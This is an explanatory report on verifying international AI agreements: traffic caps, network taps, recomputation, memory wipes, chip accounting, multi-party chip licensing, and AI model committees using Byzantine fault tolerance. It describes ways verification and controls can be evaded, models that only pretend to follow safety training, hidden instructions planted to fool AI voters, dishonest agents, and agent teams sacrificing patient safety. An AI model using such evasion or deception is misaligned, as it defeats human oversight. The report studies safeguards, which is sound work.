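Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried the idea on two connected machines with two GPUs each. Training sent 1 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. Even image generation, which peaked at 700 kilobytes a second, would fit under a cap of 1 megabyte a second. Loading a model exceeded the cap, so a working system would need an exception for this, such as a server that the verifier trusts to check the weights before passing them on.

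They call their own version "trivially spoofable", because the monitoring software ran on the machines it monitored. They also report that the engineering company Amodo Design has prototyped a limiter that runs on network cards with their own processors and would be harder to tamper with.

Even a tamper-proof cap would not stop a training run that fits inside one rack. It might not stop reinforcement learning either, which is largely inference. Training methods that communicate less also weaken such caps, although the one basic method that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested still produced bursts far above their threshold.

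Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* adds a limit on memory. Each group of chips, or pod, would have just enough memory to serve the largest existing models. Lucid's example is a rack of 72 GPUs with 13.5 terabytes of fast memory, which can serve a model with 6 trillion parameters. Training a single copy of a model ten times larger would require the memory of 36 to 71 pods, and those pods would have to exchange data constantly over capped links. A router would also send each request to a random pod, so that pods could not easily pass work to one another. Lucid estimates that training the larger model this way would take at least 350 times as many GPU-hours as usual.

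That estimate assumes a cap of 125 megabytes a second per pod. With a cap ten times higher, the penalty would fall to 35. Lucid generated the analysis with Anthropic's Claude and had not yet built the system. Lucid designed the scheme to stop models larger than today's best, so it would be less of an obstacle to a secret model of the current size. Companies would have to move web searches and other tools outside the pods, which could exchange only requests and answers.

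### Taps and recomputation

A cap measures only how much data passes. A network tap on the same cable lets a verifier check what the data was. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes how rival states could add taps to existing data centres without needing any chip that both sides trust.

The taps hash the traffic and send the signed hashes to the verifier, while the laboratory keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The laboratory loads the data for those hashes into an isolated computer system, which reruns the declared work and releases only a result in an agreed format, such as "match" or "no match". If a rack had sent out gradients, the laboratory would have to name an inference job that produced exactly those bytes, which it almost certainly could not do.

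Either side might tamper with a tap, so Cankaya suggests having several simple devices from separate supply chains hash the same traffic and compare results. The laboratory would also receive a copy of everything the tap sends out, so it could recompute the hashes and notice if the tap was leaking secrets. Guards, cameras and inspections would still have to ensure that no cable bypassed the taps.

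Tapping the links between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre, according to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026). Links inside the building carry far more data and are harder to tap.

A mismatch could be an accident, as with certificate logs. Cankaya warns that the taps will deter less if a laboratory can dismiss every mismatch as a glitch, and that the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every glitch as a breach. The two sides would need to learn the common causes of false alarms in advance, and agree on how much more the laboratory must disclose after each mismatch.

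### Whose computer reruns the work?

A verifier that supplies the computer can be sure which program ran. The verifier can read the laboratory's code, check that the model is on an approved list and confirm that the job was inference. The computer does not have to be fast. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a similar server to detect theft of a model's weights. It suggests keeping the server's code simple enough to monitor closely, and having independent teams run several such servers.

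But the verifier's computer then holds the laboratory's weights, code and customers' messages, and it might leak them. Physical isolation can slow a leak without making it harmless. At a thousand bits a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak, but a 4,000-character description of a new training method would take 32 seconds.

A laboratory that supplies the computer keeps its secrets on its own hardware. The verifier sees only commitments to the inputs and outputs, their sizes and the time the job took. This evidence can show that some program turned the recorded inputs into the recorded outputs, but that program might have been a training step. A zero-knowledge proof could show more without exposing the weights, and Cankaya would switch to such proofs if they became practical enough.

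### Compartments

In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose testing whether a data centre's work is compartmentalized, without requiring the laboratory to reveal confidential information. Work is compartmentalized if it splits into separate jobs, each with a small input, a small output and little computation. They argue that inference naturally has this property and that frontier training cannot have it, even with algorithms designed to pass the test.

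The laboratory first commits to a fixed set of weights and code. It must then be able to reproduce any output using only those weights and code, one small input and a limited amount of computation. A very long conversation of a million tokens takes up about 2 megabytes. A training run on a trillion tokens, which is short by current standards, uses a million times as much data and needs at least a million times as much computation.

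The laboratory could try to cut the training run into pieces the size of a conversation. But each piece has to start from the weights the last piece produced, and from other running values the training software keeps. None of this is in the fixed set, so it would count as input. For a very large model it comes to 10 to 20 terabytes, or 5 to 10 million times the size of a conversation. The laboratory might find ways to shrink it, but would have to do so by a factor of millions.

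The test works only if the verifier sees every input. A rack that secretly kept the changed weights in memory between jobs would not need to receive them again as input.

### Wiping the memory

A verifier can limit what a rack keeps by requiring the laboratory to overwrite the rack's memory and prove that it has done so. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* tests a method in which the verifier sends a short random value, from which the machine calculates enough random-looking data to fill its memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows very little time for each answer. A machine that had kept a secret model would not have room for all the data, so it would have to recalculate any missing part within that time.

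Amodo makes that calculation too slow. Each stored value depends on many earlier ones, so recalculating it takes a long series of hashes. The processor in Amodo's test could compute about 40,900 hashes in the millisecond allowed, but recalculating a missing value would take at least 65,536. All the memory has to be full at the same time, because otherwise the laboratory could move a secret model from one disk to another during the wipe.

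Amodo first wiped more than 1.9 of the 2 gigabytes of memory in a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer. It then measured speeds on a server with NVIDIA H200 chips and used them to estimate that wiping everything except the disks in a GB200 tray, one shelf of a more recent rack, would take about 43 minutes.

The disks are the main obstacle. Amodo's test disk was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160, so filling one terabyte took about an hour and 35 minutes. At that speed, the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system would take about 24 hours to fill, though Amodo has not completed a wipe of that size.

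One way to shorten the wipe is to keep the disks outside the racks. Each rack would then need to wipe only its working memory, which would bring the time back to about 43 minutes, and it could reload approved weights over a fast link. A daily wipe of that length would use 3% of the chips' time, whereas a weekly 24-hour wipe would use 14%. Amodo also plans to test writing to several disks at once. The wipe would still miss some memory, such as the space that holds the operating system, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe network switches.

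Daily wipes may be too infrequent in any case. Under a cap of 10 megabytes a second, a rack could receive 864 gigabytes between wipes, most of a one-terabyte update. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calls for wipes every few minutes, far more often than Amodo's method can manage on current hardware.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives two alternatives to such frequent wipes. Recomputation could be accurate enough to leave less than 0.01% of the traffic for hidden data, or the verifier could account for more than 95% of the chips' computation or memory. The post argues that any one of these three measures would probably make training with current algorithms impractical. It found no prototype that met any of the targets, but a later note calls it feasible to develop such prototypes at short notice.

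To account for chip time, the verifier reruns a sample of answers, checking that they came from the declared model and measuring how much chip time they take. It then compares the total chip time for all the declared answers with the chips' capacity. Dean and Larsen's ledger would allow a similar comparison, but it relies on hours the company records rather than hours the verifier measures.

The 95% target assumes that a cheat may already have about 5% of its computing power in secret data centres, so hiding less than another 5% in declared buildings would gain it little. But honest companies have quiet periods when chips sit idle, and in the totals an idle chip looks the same as one doing secret work.

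A power meter could help, because a busy chip draws more electricity than an idle one. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates how much hidden work could go undetected by such a meter. If the verifier knows only the power reading and the number format of the declared work, the worst-case limit on hidden work is about 20 times as high as under the paper's strictest assumptions. Some of those assumptions are about the cheater, such as the type and number format of the work it is hiding. A verifier who got these wrong would set the limit too low.

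Tests on data-centre hardware are under way. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200s. It also says that Lucid is running a test site on H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures.

### Chips that nobody declared

Finding undeclared chips takes sales records, factory audits, inspections and intelligence. An agreement also has to specify which chips it covers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a compute threshold, the amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible, and considers how to track the AI accelerators that could reach it. It leaves open whether someone could also use consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors to break an agreement.

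Plan A begins with the supply of new chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments could order both to sell only to licensed customers and send auditors to check. Most existing chips sit in data centres too large to hide easily, and customer records would help trace the rest. The chips would then move to licensed sites, where each side could inspect the other's and install monitoring equipment, which Astral Codex Ten estimates would take one to two years to develop.

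The AI Futures Project does not expect the search to find everything. It estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, begun a year before the deal, could hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power when the deal starts without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The forecasters give an 80% chance that the true figure lies in this range. Astral Codex Ten uses 1.5%, just above that range, while *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* allows for about 5% of a developer's own computing power.

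Even these small shares represent a lot of computing power. Plan A's scenario has computing power equal to about 200 million H100 chips at the start of 2029, so the shares equal 200,000 to 2.8 million H100s. In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000. By Shavit's figures, that many H100s could carry out about 1.6 × 10²⁸ operations in a year, about 16,000 times the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty.

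Plan A therefore leaves open the possibility that someone will secretly train a forbidden model. It relies on such a project falling far behind the monitored ones, which would have hundreds of times as much computing power. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a project with 1.5% of the chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave its owner a decisive advantage.

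Checks on declared chips could also make a secret model less useful. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists a rule that any model used for large-scale inference must have a declared training history. A state that trained a model in secret could then run it only on its hidden chips, unless it could also forge that history.

The decade-long delay depends on how much a secret project can do with each chip. Better algorithms would let it do more, and it could copy them from the monitored laboratories, especially since Plan A would make AI research public. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that the monitored companies advance mainly by adding chips, which a secret project cannot copy.

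## Can several parties hold joint control of AI chips?

Inspectors who discover a forbidden training run still have to stop it, and the violator controls the building where the chips are. Some proposals would therefore give other parties some control over the chips from the start. A chip would run only while it had a recent licence, and each licence would need signatures from several parties, such as five out of seven.

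### How a licence works

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes how to build this into a chip. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, would each control a simple operation the chip needs, such as addition or routing data. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip like NVIDIA's H100.

Each block generates a fresh random number, or nonce, which the chip's owner passes on to the signers. If they approve, they sign the nonce and send the signature back as a licence. The block checks the signature against a public key that the factory wired into the chip, then increases its usage allowance. Each operation uses one unit of the allowance, and the block stops working when none is left. The owner can't reuse a licence, because it works only for the nonce that the signers approved. The signers could share the private key through a threshold signature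 scheme.

The owner renews the licence by sending a new nonce before the allowance runs out. The signers refuse by doing nothing. Petrie chose this design, known as a dead man's switch, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that may be shielded, offline and in an unknown place.

A refusal takes effect only when the allowance runs out. By Shavit's figures, 100,000 H100s with a week's allowance left could still carry out about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. With a day's allowance, they could carry out just under 10²⁵, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities.

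The signers would also have to sign a large number of licences. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion licences a day. Computers would have to issue these automatically, so people would step in mainly to refuse a licence.

A licence could instead cover a single training job. The chip would then have to check that it was running the approved code, which raises all the difficulties of attestation.

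### Who can stop the chips?

If a licence needs k of n signatures, any k members can keep the chips running, and any n − k + 1 members can stop the chips by not signing.

| Rule | Members needed to stop the chips | Members needed to keep them running | Chance that a renewal fails | Chance that corrupt members can issue licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 1 | 2 | 2% | 1% |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 0.03% | 2.8% |
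| 5-of-7 | 3 | 5 | 0.003% | 0.02% |

The last two columns assume that each member is unreachable 1% of the time and has a 10% chance of being corrupt enough to sign anything. With weekly renewals, a 2-of-2 group would miss about one renewal a year, while a 2-of-3 group would miss about one every 64 years.

Under a 2-of-2 rule, each of two rival laboratories has a veto. Adding a neutral third member removes that veto, but a laboratory then needs only the neutral member's agreement to keep its chips running against its rival's wishes. Under a 5-of-7 rule, two corrupt members can neither stop the chips nor license them.

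These percentages also assume that members fail independently. That is least likely to hold in a crisis such as a war, when allied governments would probably all refuse on the same day. If three of the seven members belong to one alliance, that alliance has a veto.

A licensing group needs three members to tolerate one dishonest member, while a shared log needs four, because two licences usually don't conflict. But if the group also enforces a cap on total usage, the dishonest member could approve one licence with one honest member and a second with the other, and the two licences together could exceed the cap.

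### The main proposals

With offline licensing, a chip needs a new licence from time to time but no constant connection. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a version from the research organisation RAND in which a GPU with an expired licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. Owners could still retrieve their data, but 100,000 of these slowed chips could do as much work as 1,000 at normal performance. The scheme resembles Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks extra features on Intel's processors.

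Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) could enforce agreed rules about what AI chips do, as well as switch them on and off. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a sealed enclosure that holds one or more AI chips and a separate "guarantee processor". This processor encrypts and authenticates the data that leaves the chip, and its firmware can enforce the rules. It could also require a firmware update every three months or so and block the chip if none arrived.

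According to Ansari, FlexHEG's designers suggest licences that need approval from all, or a majority, of a chosen group of governments. If somebody broke into the enclosure, it would wipe its secrets and could permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. A single guarantee processor is easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, but it gives attackers a single target. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers both retrofitting existing hardware and building the features into new chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls FlexHEG conceptual and recommends pursuing offline licensing in parallel.

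In January 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, suggested that industrial AI chips should need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could license all chips or none. This would prevent anyone from using the system to punish one country, but the bodies also couldn't stop one violator without stopping everyone else. A smuggled chip could use the same signatures as a declared one. Each chip would also need a reliable clock or some other safeguard. Otherwise an owner could leave chips idle, save up the weekly signatures and use them after the bodies stopped signing.

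Under Plan A, American chips would need regular codes from China, and Chinese chips would need codes from the United States, as Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, explains in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Each country can also switch off its own chips, so this amounts to a 2-of-2 rule, in which a chip runs only if both countries allow it.

Kokotajlo accepts that somebody might hack the codes or hide a backdoor in the system. As a cruder safeguard, the United States could build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China in a country such as Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could seize the other's data centres. The staff would probably destroy the chips first, which would achieve the same result. Kokotajlo thinks this would be less likely to start a world war than missile strikes on data centres near Washington.

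### What exists so far

Several of the parts needed for joint control exist separately, such as drand's threshold signature and the H100's factory-installed key and firmware checks. But Ansari's April 2026 survey of 20 mechanisms found no prototype of multi-party control of training runs. It lists open questions, including how to manage the keys, who should sign, and what to do when a signer does not respond. The pilot that Amodo described later in 2026 tests recomputation, not joint licensing.

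Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. A programme that began in April 2026 would therefore finish between late 2031 and early 2034.

Controls outside the chip could be available sooner than controls on it. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) see no technological hurdles to data-centre controls, including kill switches. They give on-chip mechanisms their lowest rating, which is for technologies that lack functional prototypes. Two governments could, for example, jointly guard a data centre's main power switch, but they would be relying on the guards instead of cryptography.

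### When the signatures stop

A chip cannot detect why a licence has not arrived. The signers may have refused, a war may have cut the cables, or the owner may have disconnected the chip from the network. So the designers have to choose one response for all these cases.

If the chip keeps running when messages stop arriving, its owner can defeat the system by blocking all messages, including any order to stop, and blaming an outage. If the chip stops instead, an honest owner loses service whenever the network fails for long enough, and an attacker who can cut the connection can stop the chip without holding a key. Only a chip that stops by default can restrain an uncooperative owner, so most of the remaining choices concern how quickly and completely it stops.

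Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a backup. However, the allowance in his design returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a power cut during a network failure would stop the chips immediately, even if their licences had days left.

A longer licence protects honest owners from outages but gives a violator more time. The best length would also change as the world built more chips. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* uses the AI Futures Project's estimates to calculate that the extra chips built under Plan A would make an intelligence explosion 25 times faster by 2033 and about 600 times faster by 2040. An explosion that would originally have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and 15 hours in 2040. A one-week licence issued just before a violation would last for half of the 2033 explosion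 and far longer than the 2040 one. By 2040, the signers might have to renew licences every few hours, and an outage of that length would stop the chips.

A partial shutdown would do less damage. An unlicensed FlexHEG chip might still serve approved models but not train new ones. Hospitals and businesses could then keep working during a dispute, if the guarantee processor could reliably tell the two kinds of work apart.

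Plan A calls for the new chips to stop running if war breaks out. Kokotajlo gives a conflict over Taiwan as one way the deal could collapse. If the chips built under the deal kept running, both countries would start racing with far more computing power than they had before the deal.

But China would lose a larger share of its computing power than the United States would. Forethought notes that under Plan A, each country also keeps some chips in storage, beyond the other's reach. In the plan's figures for 2040, China has a little over half as much computing power as the United States before a halt and a tenth as much afterwards. A Chinese government that expected a war would therefore have a strong reason to secretly disable the controls on its own chips first.

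In a dispute short of war, governments might use the halt too readily or not at all. Kokotajlo wants the halt to seriously harm the country that uses it, so that nobody threatens to stop another country's chips over a tariff. Forethought replies that the prospect of that harm could also protect a real violator. Under Plan A, a government that stops a violator's chips can expect to lose its own, so fear of retaliation discourages enforcement, whereas with nuclear weapons it discourages the first attack. Kokotajlo answers that governments would accept the loss if they were frightened enough, and would handle lesser dangers through ordinary diplomacy.

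Whether people or computers renew the licences could affect what happens when a government cannot make up its mind. If people have to approve each renewal, the licence will lapse and the chips will stop. If computers renew licences automatically, a violator's chips will keep running while the government is undecided.

More countries make the problem harder. If five powers each have a veto and each is unreachable 1% of the time, about one renewal in 20 will fail. Without vetoes, a majority could license a training run that the others saw as a threat to their survival. Forethought raises a similar worry that if only China could reach some of Europe's data centres, the United States would have to trust China to stop them.

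### Objections and replies

Joint control creates new targets for sabotage. Under a 5-of-7 rule, for example, a thief with five keys could issue unlimited licences, and a saboteur who destroyed three keys and all their backups could disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends storing encrypted backups in several places, and using different keys for different batches of chips so that a theft does less damage.

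The chips could also contain a hidden flaw. Petrie's main aim is to stop a secret private project with a budget of about $1 billion, and he treats resisting a state with physical access as a more ambitious goal. A state might tamper with the design or the factory, so inspectors would have to take apart a sample of finished chips and compare them with the approved design.

Another objection is that key holders could demand concessions in return for their signatures. Ansari considers politics the main obstacle to remote disablement, because many states would refuse to give anyone that much leverage. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman objects that proposals for the US government to track and remotely disable chips amount to "an enormous transfer of power to one actor: America".

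Requiring several signatures would prevent any one government from licensing chips alone, though under a 2-of-2 rule either government could still stop the chips by refusing to sign. Countries without a key would gain little. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites figures showing that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. Gomes favours controls like FlexHEG, but under a multilateral body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Plan A offers other countries access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates, but Astral Codex Ten describes their role as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

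Astral Codex Ten compares the burden of Plan A's chip rules on ordinary users to that of American rules on medicines such as Xanax. Factories and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and AI chips might cost a few percent more, but nobody would need a licence for a phone or laptop. But it also says the medicine rules occasionally cause crippling shortages. A halt would be much more sudden, and Kokotajlo expects the economic damage to grow as more of the economy depends on AI. Exempting essential services would reduce the harm, but the exempt chips would be the obvious place to hide forbidden training.

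### Chip makers and governments

NVIDIA rejects remote controls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the company's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The US bill it describes would require companies to verify that advanced chips stay in authorised locations, to keep them from reaching foreign adversaries. The Fund supports the bill and says it explicitly forbids kill switches. However, the clause it cites concerns what the bill may be read to require, so a company might still be free to add a kill switch voluntarily.

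The Chinese government has treated foreign control over chips as a security threat. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. Under Plan A, both governments would have to order their own chip makers to install a switch that the other country controlled.

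## Do the guarantees hold when the members are AI systems?

Signing licences for a million chips or reading a workload log with a million lines would require computers. AI models could do some of this work and check one another. In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, deVadoss and Artzt (2025) propose such mutual checking as a way to make AI systems safer in general.

### A committee of models

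deVadoss and Artzt start from the fact that nobody can guarantee the safety of a single large model. Users find ways around its refusals, it may only pretend to follow its safety training, and mathematical verification doesn't scale to its size. They therefore assume that any model may fail or deceive, and design a system that can survive this.

To tolerate f malicious models, the system gives 3f + 1 models the same input for each important decision and has them work in isolation. It acts only if at least 2f + 1 of them choose the same action. With four models, one malicious model cannot trigger an action alone, and the designers don't need to know which model it is or how it will misbehave. A protocol such as PBFT also stops a model from causing disagreement by sending the others conflicting messages.

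The Space Shuttle used a similar arrangement, in which four computers ran the same software and outvoted any that disagreed. A fifth had independently written software, in case a bug affected all four. deVadoss and Artzt want AI committees to be diverse too, with models from different vendors that use different designs, training data and hardware. Tolerating even one bad model takes about four times as much computation.

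The guarantee covers only a limited number of simultaneous failures, so it offers no protection if one cause makes most members fail together. deVadoss and Artzt accept that a flaw affecting more than f models voids the guarantee, and that models with the same bias could agree on a bad decision. The models also share their input, so an attacker can hide instructions in a document that all four read, and the attack succeeds if it fools three of them.

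It is also harder to tell which member is at fault. In ordinary replicated systems, every computer runs the same calculation, so a different answer indicates a fault. deVadoss and Artzt describe a self-driving car in which four modules identify an object as a plastic bag and a fifth mistakes it for a person. The car correctly drives on, but the vote would be the same if the object were a person and only the fifth module recognised it.

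### Seven voters

Suppose seven models vote on whether a job in a laboratory's log is capabilities research, and each misclassifies 10% of jobs. A group of seven can tolerate two faulty members, with a quorum of five. If the models' errors are independent, the formula for an unlucky committee draw gives five or more wrong votes on about one job in 5,700. If three or four models are wrong, neither answer gets five votes and the job goes to a human.

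Now suppose 5% of the jobs have misleading descriptions that fool all seven models. On the other jobs, each model errs independently 5.3% of the time. Each is still wrong about 10% of all jobs, so testing the models one at a time would reveal no difference.

| Result of the vote | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 97.4% | 94.6% |
| No quorum | 2.6% | 0.4% |
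| Wrong answer | 0.02% | 5.0% |

The committee now certifies a wrong answer about 280 times as often. Adding more models with the same weakness would not help, because they would get the misleading jobs wrong too. The signatures would not identify a culprit either, since every model followed the protocol.

The correlation between any two models' errors in this example is 0.47, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes a correlated group is worth:

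```
effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)
```

Seven voters with a correlation of 0.47 are worth about 1.8 independent ones. Even a thousand would be worth only 2.1.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Real models' errors are often this closely related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. More accurate models were more likely to share mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

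*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models. Its measure of similarity subtracts the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would show by chance. Nine models also judged other models' answers without an answer key, and they favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model from Meta 67% correct, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test. Similarity still predicted higher marks after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy.

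Using the same model several times helps very little. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on yes-or-no tasks such as checking facts and computer code. When they ran one model repeatedly with some randomness, the correlation between its votes was typically almost 1. Between openly available models from different families, it was about 0.6, measured as an estimate of the similarity underlying the yes-or-no votes. By their formula, if each voter is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, a majority vote would be wrong about 14% of the time even with infinitely many voters.

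Choosing different vendors helps, but perhaps not by much. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models on a mix of questions and found an average correlation of 0.53 between models in the same vendor's family and 0.46 between models in different families. Models can also be similar in ways that their vendors' names don't reveal. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both models got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

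Averages can understate how often every model fails at once. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. That was about 2.5 times as many as expected from the correlations between pairs of models. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

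These studies measured mistakes on tests, not deliberate sabotage. Models from rival companies might make the same mistakes in mathematics without sharing a hidden goal, so a committee could still be useful against a single treacherous model. Even without sabotage, however, shared mistakes are a problem for an auditor who wants to detect false labels in a log.

Before relying on a committee, auditors could test it on jobs they have already classified by hand and count how often several models fail together. Li and Hai set the number of votes required using such measurements and the cost of each type of error. This reduced the cost of errors by about 16% compared with a simple majority, although most of the reduction came from considering the costs. *Hidden Clones* (2026) suggests counting votes by model family, so that ten near-copies don't outvote three different models. Adding a human or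 a simple rule-based program could also make shared failures less likely, as the Shuttle's fifth computer was meant to do.

### Can AI agents reach agreement?

In a simple vote, ordinary software counts the answers, but some systems instead let AI agents negotiate in plain language until they agree. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents up to 50 rounds to settle on one of their starting numbers. The agents had no reason to prefer any particular number. Even with no faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger of two small Qwen models succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%. For the larger model, merely mentioning in the prompt that dishonest agents might be present lowered the success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

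Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four dishonest agents to eight honest ones. The groups rarely settled on a wrong result but often ran out of time, which means they lost liveness more than safety. This was a fairly mild test, because a dishonest agent had to send everyone the same message.

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) shows that ordinary code can fix much of this. The experiments used 15 honest agents running a small Llama model, plus a varying number of dishonest ones. The agents often failed to agree on a number even when less than a third of the group was dishonest. Anand and Pappas then added a filter from classical consensus research. To guard against up to f dishonest agents, it discards the f highest and f lowest proposals and shows each honest agent only the rest. Agreement rose to about 100%. The filter also worked when Anand and Pappas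 overestimated the number of dishonest agents.

The dishonest agents in this experiment proposed extreme numbers and didn't know about the filter. Anand and Pappas warn that a cleverer opponent could choose numbers within the honest agents' range. Their filter also has to sort the proposals, which is easy to do with numbers but not with plans or written judgements.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups of AI agents solving school mathematics problems stayed reliable even with six malicious members out of seven, far more than the one-third limit allows. This doesn't disprove the theorem, because an agent can solve a mathematics problem itself and ignore the others. An agent working as an auditor can't work out alone what another auditor saw in a data centre. The paper also proposes giving more weight to confident agents. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under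 Byzantine Faults* (2026) objects that this relies on dishonest agents to report their confidence honestly, and has the receiving agent judge confidence instead.

Stronger models may do better. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, had 36 agents, none of them faulty, try to agree on a colour, with half earning more for red and half for blue. ChatGPT 5.6-sol agents agreed in 71% of their games, while agents using six older open models agreed in 7.6%, though they played under a wider range of conditions. The ChatGPT agents never agreed when they could not send messages and were in tight clusters with few links between clusters.

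Prompts can also affect whom agents support. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes a transcript of a leader election in which agents campaigned in blocs based on model family. One agent ran on Qwen, but its prompt identified it as a GPT model, and it urged another agent to join a united GPT front. In Raft or PBFT, honest members vote according to fixed code, so changing their labels cannot split them in this way.

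### Naming a safety lead

Agents can also produce an unsafe result when none of them is trying to cause harm. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but it was impossible to meet both requirements.

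The teams usually gave up more safety than a single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between team and single agent of the five models, so a model's result on one task was a poor guide to its result on the other.

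Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some teams. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not close the gap on the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy was to name one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

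Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice harm or try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically explained 84% of the safety gap on the sepsis task, but the link was weaker on the news task. Another Claude model classified the behaviours from transcripts, so it might share some of the agents' blind spots. The safety scores, however, came from test data.

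A safety lead resembles an elected leader in that a single member takes on a job that might otherwise go undone. However, the manager appoints the lead, and unlike in PBFT, no quorum checks the lead's work. Every agent in the experiment was trying to cooperate, but a dishonest lead with access to every file could do more damage than an ordinary member. The lead also runs the same model as the team, so it may miss the same dangers.

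### Many agents, one owner

Voting also requires a way to decide who gets a vote. Douceur showed that one participant can pose as many participants when nobody vouches for identities, and AI makes this easier because each false identity can hold a conversation and do real work. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) points out that creating another agent costs almost nothing, and suggests limiting how fast new identities can appear and charging operators to register them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people.

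In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, a system of public registries where anyone can list an agent and review others. By May 2026 it had more than 170,000 agents on three blockchains. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% of agents had a valid description and a working service. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as probable false identities, based on signs of coordination. Faking or destroying a reputation typically cost less than six cents.

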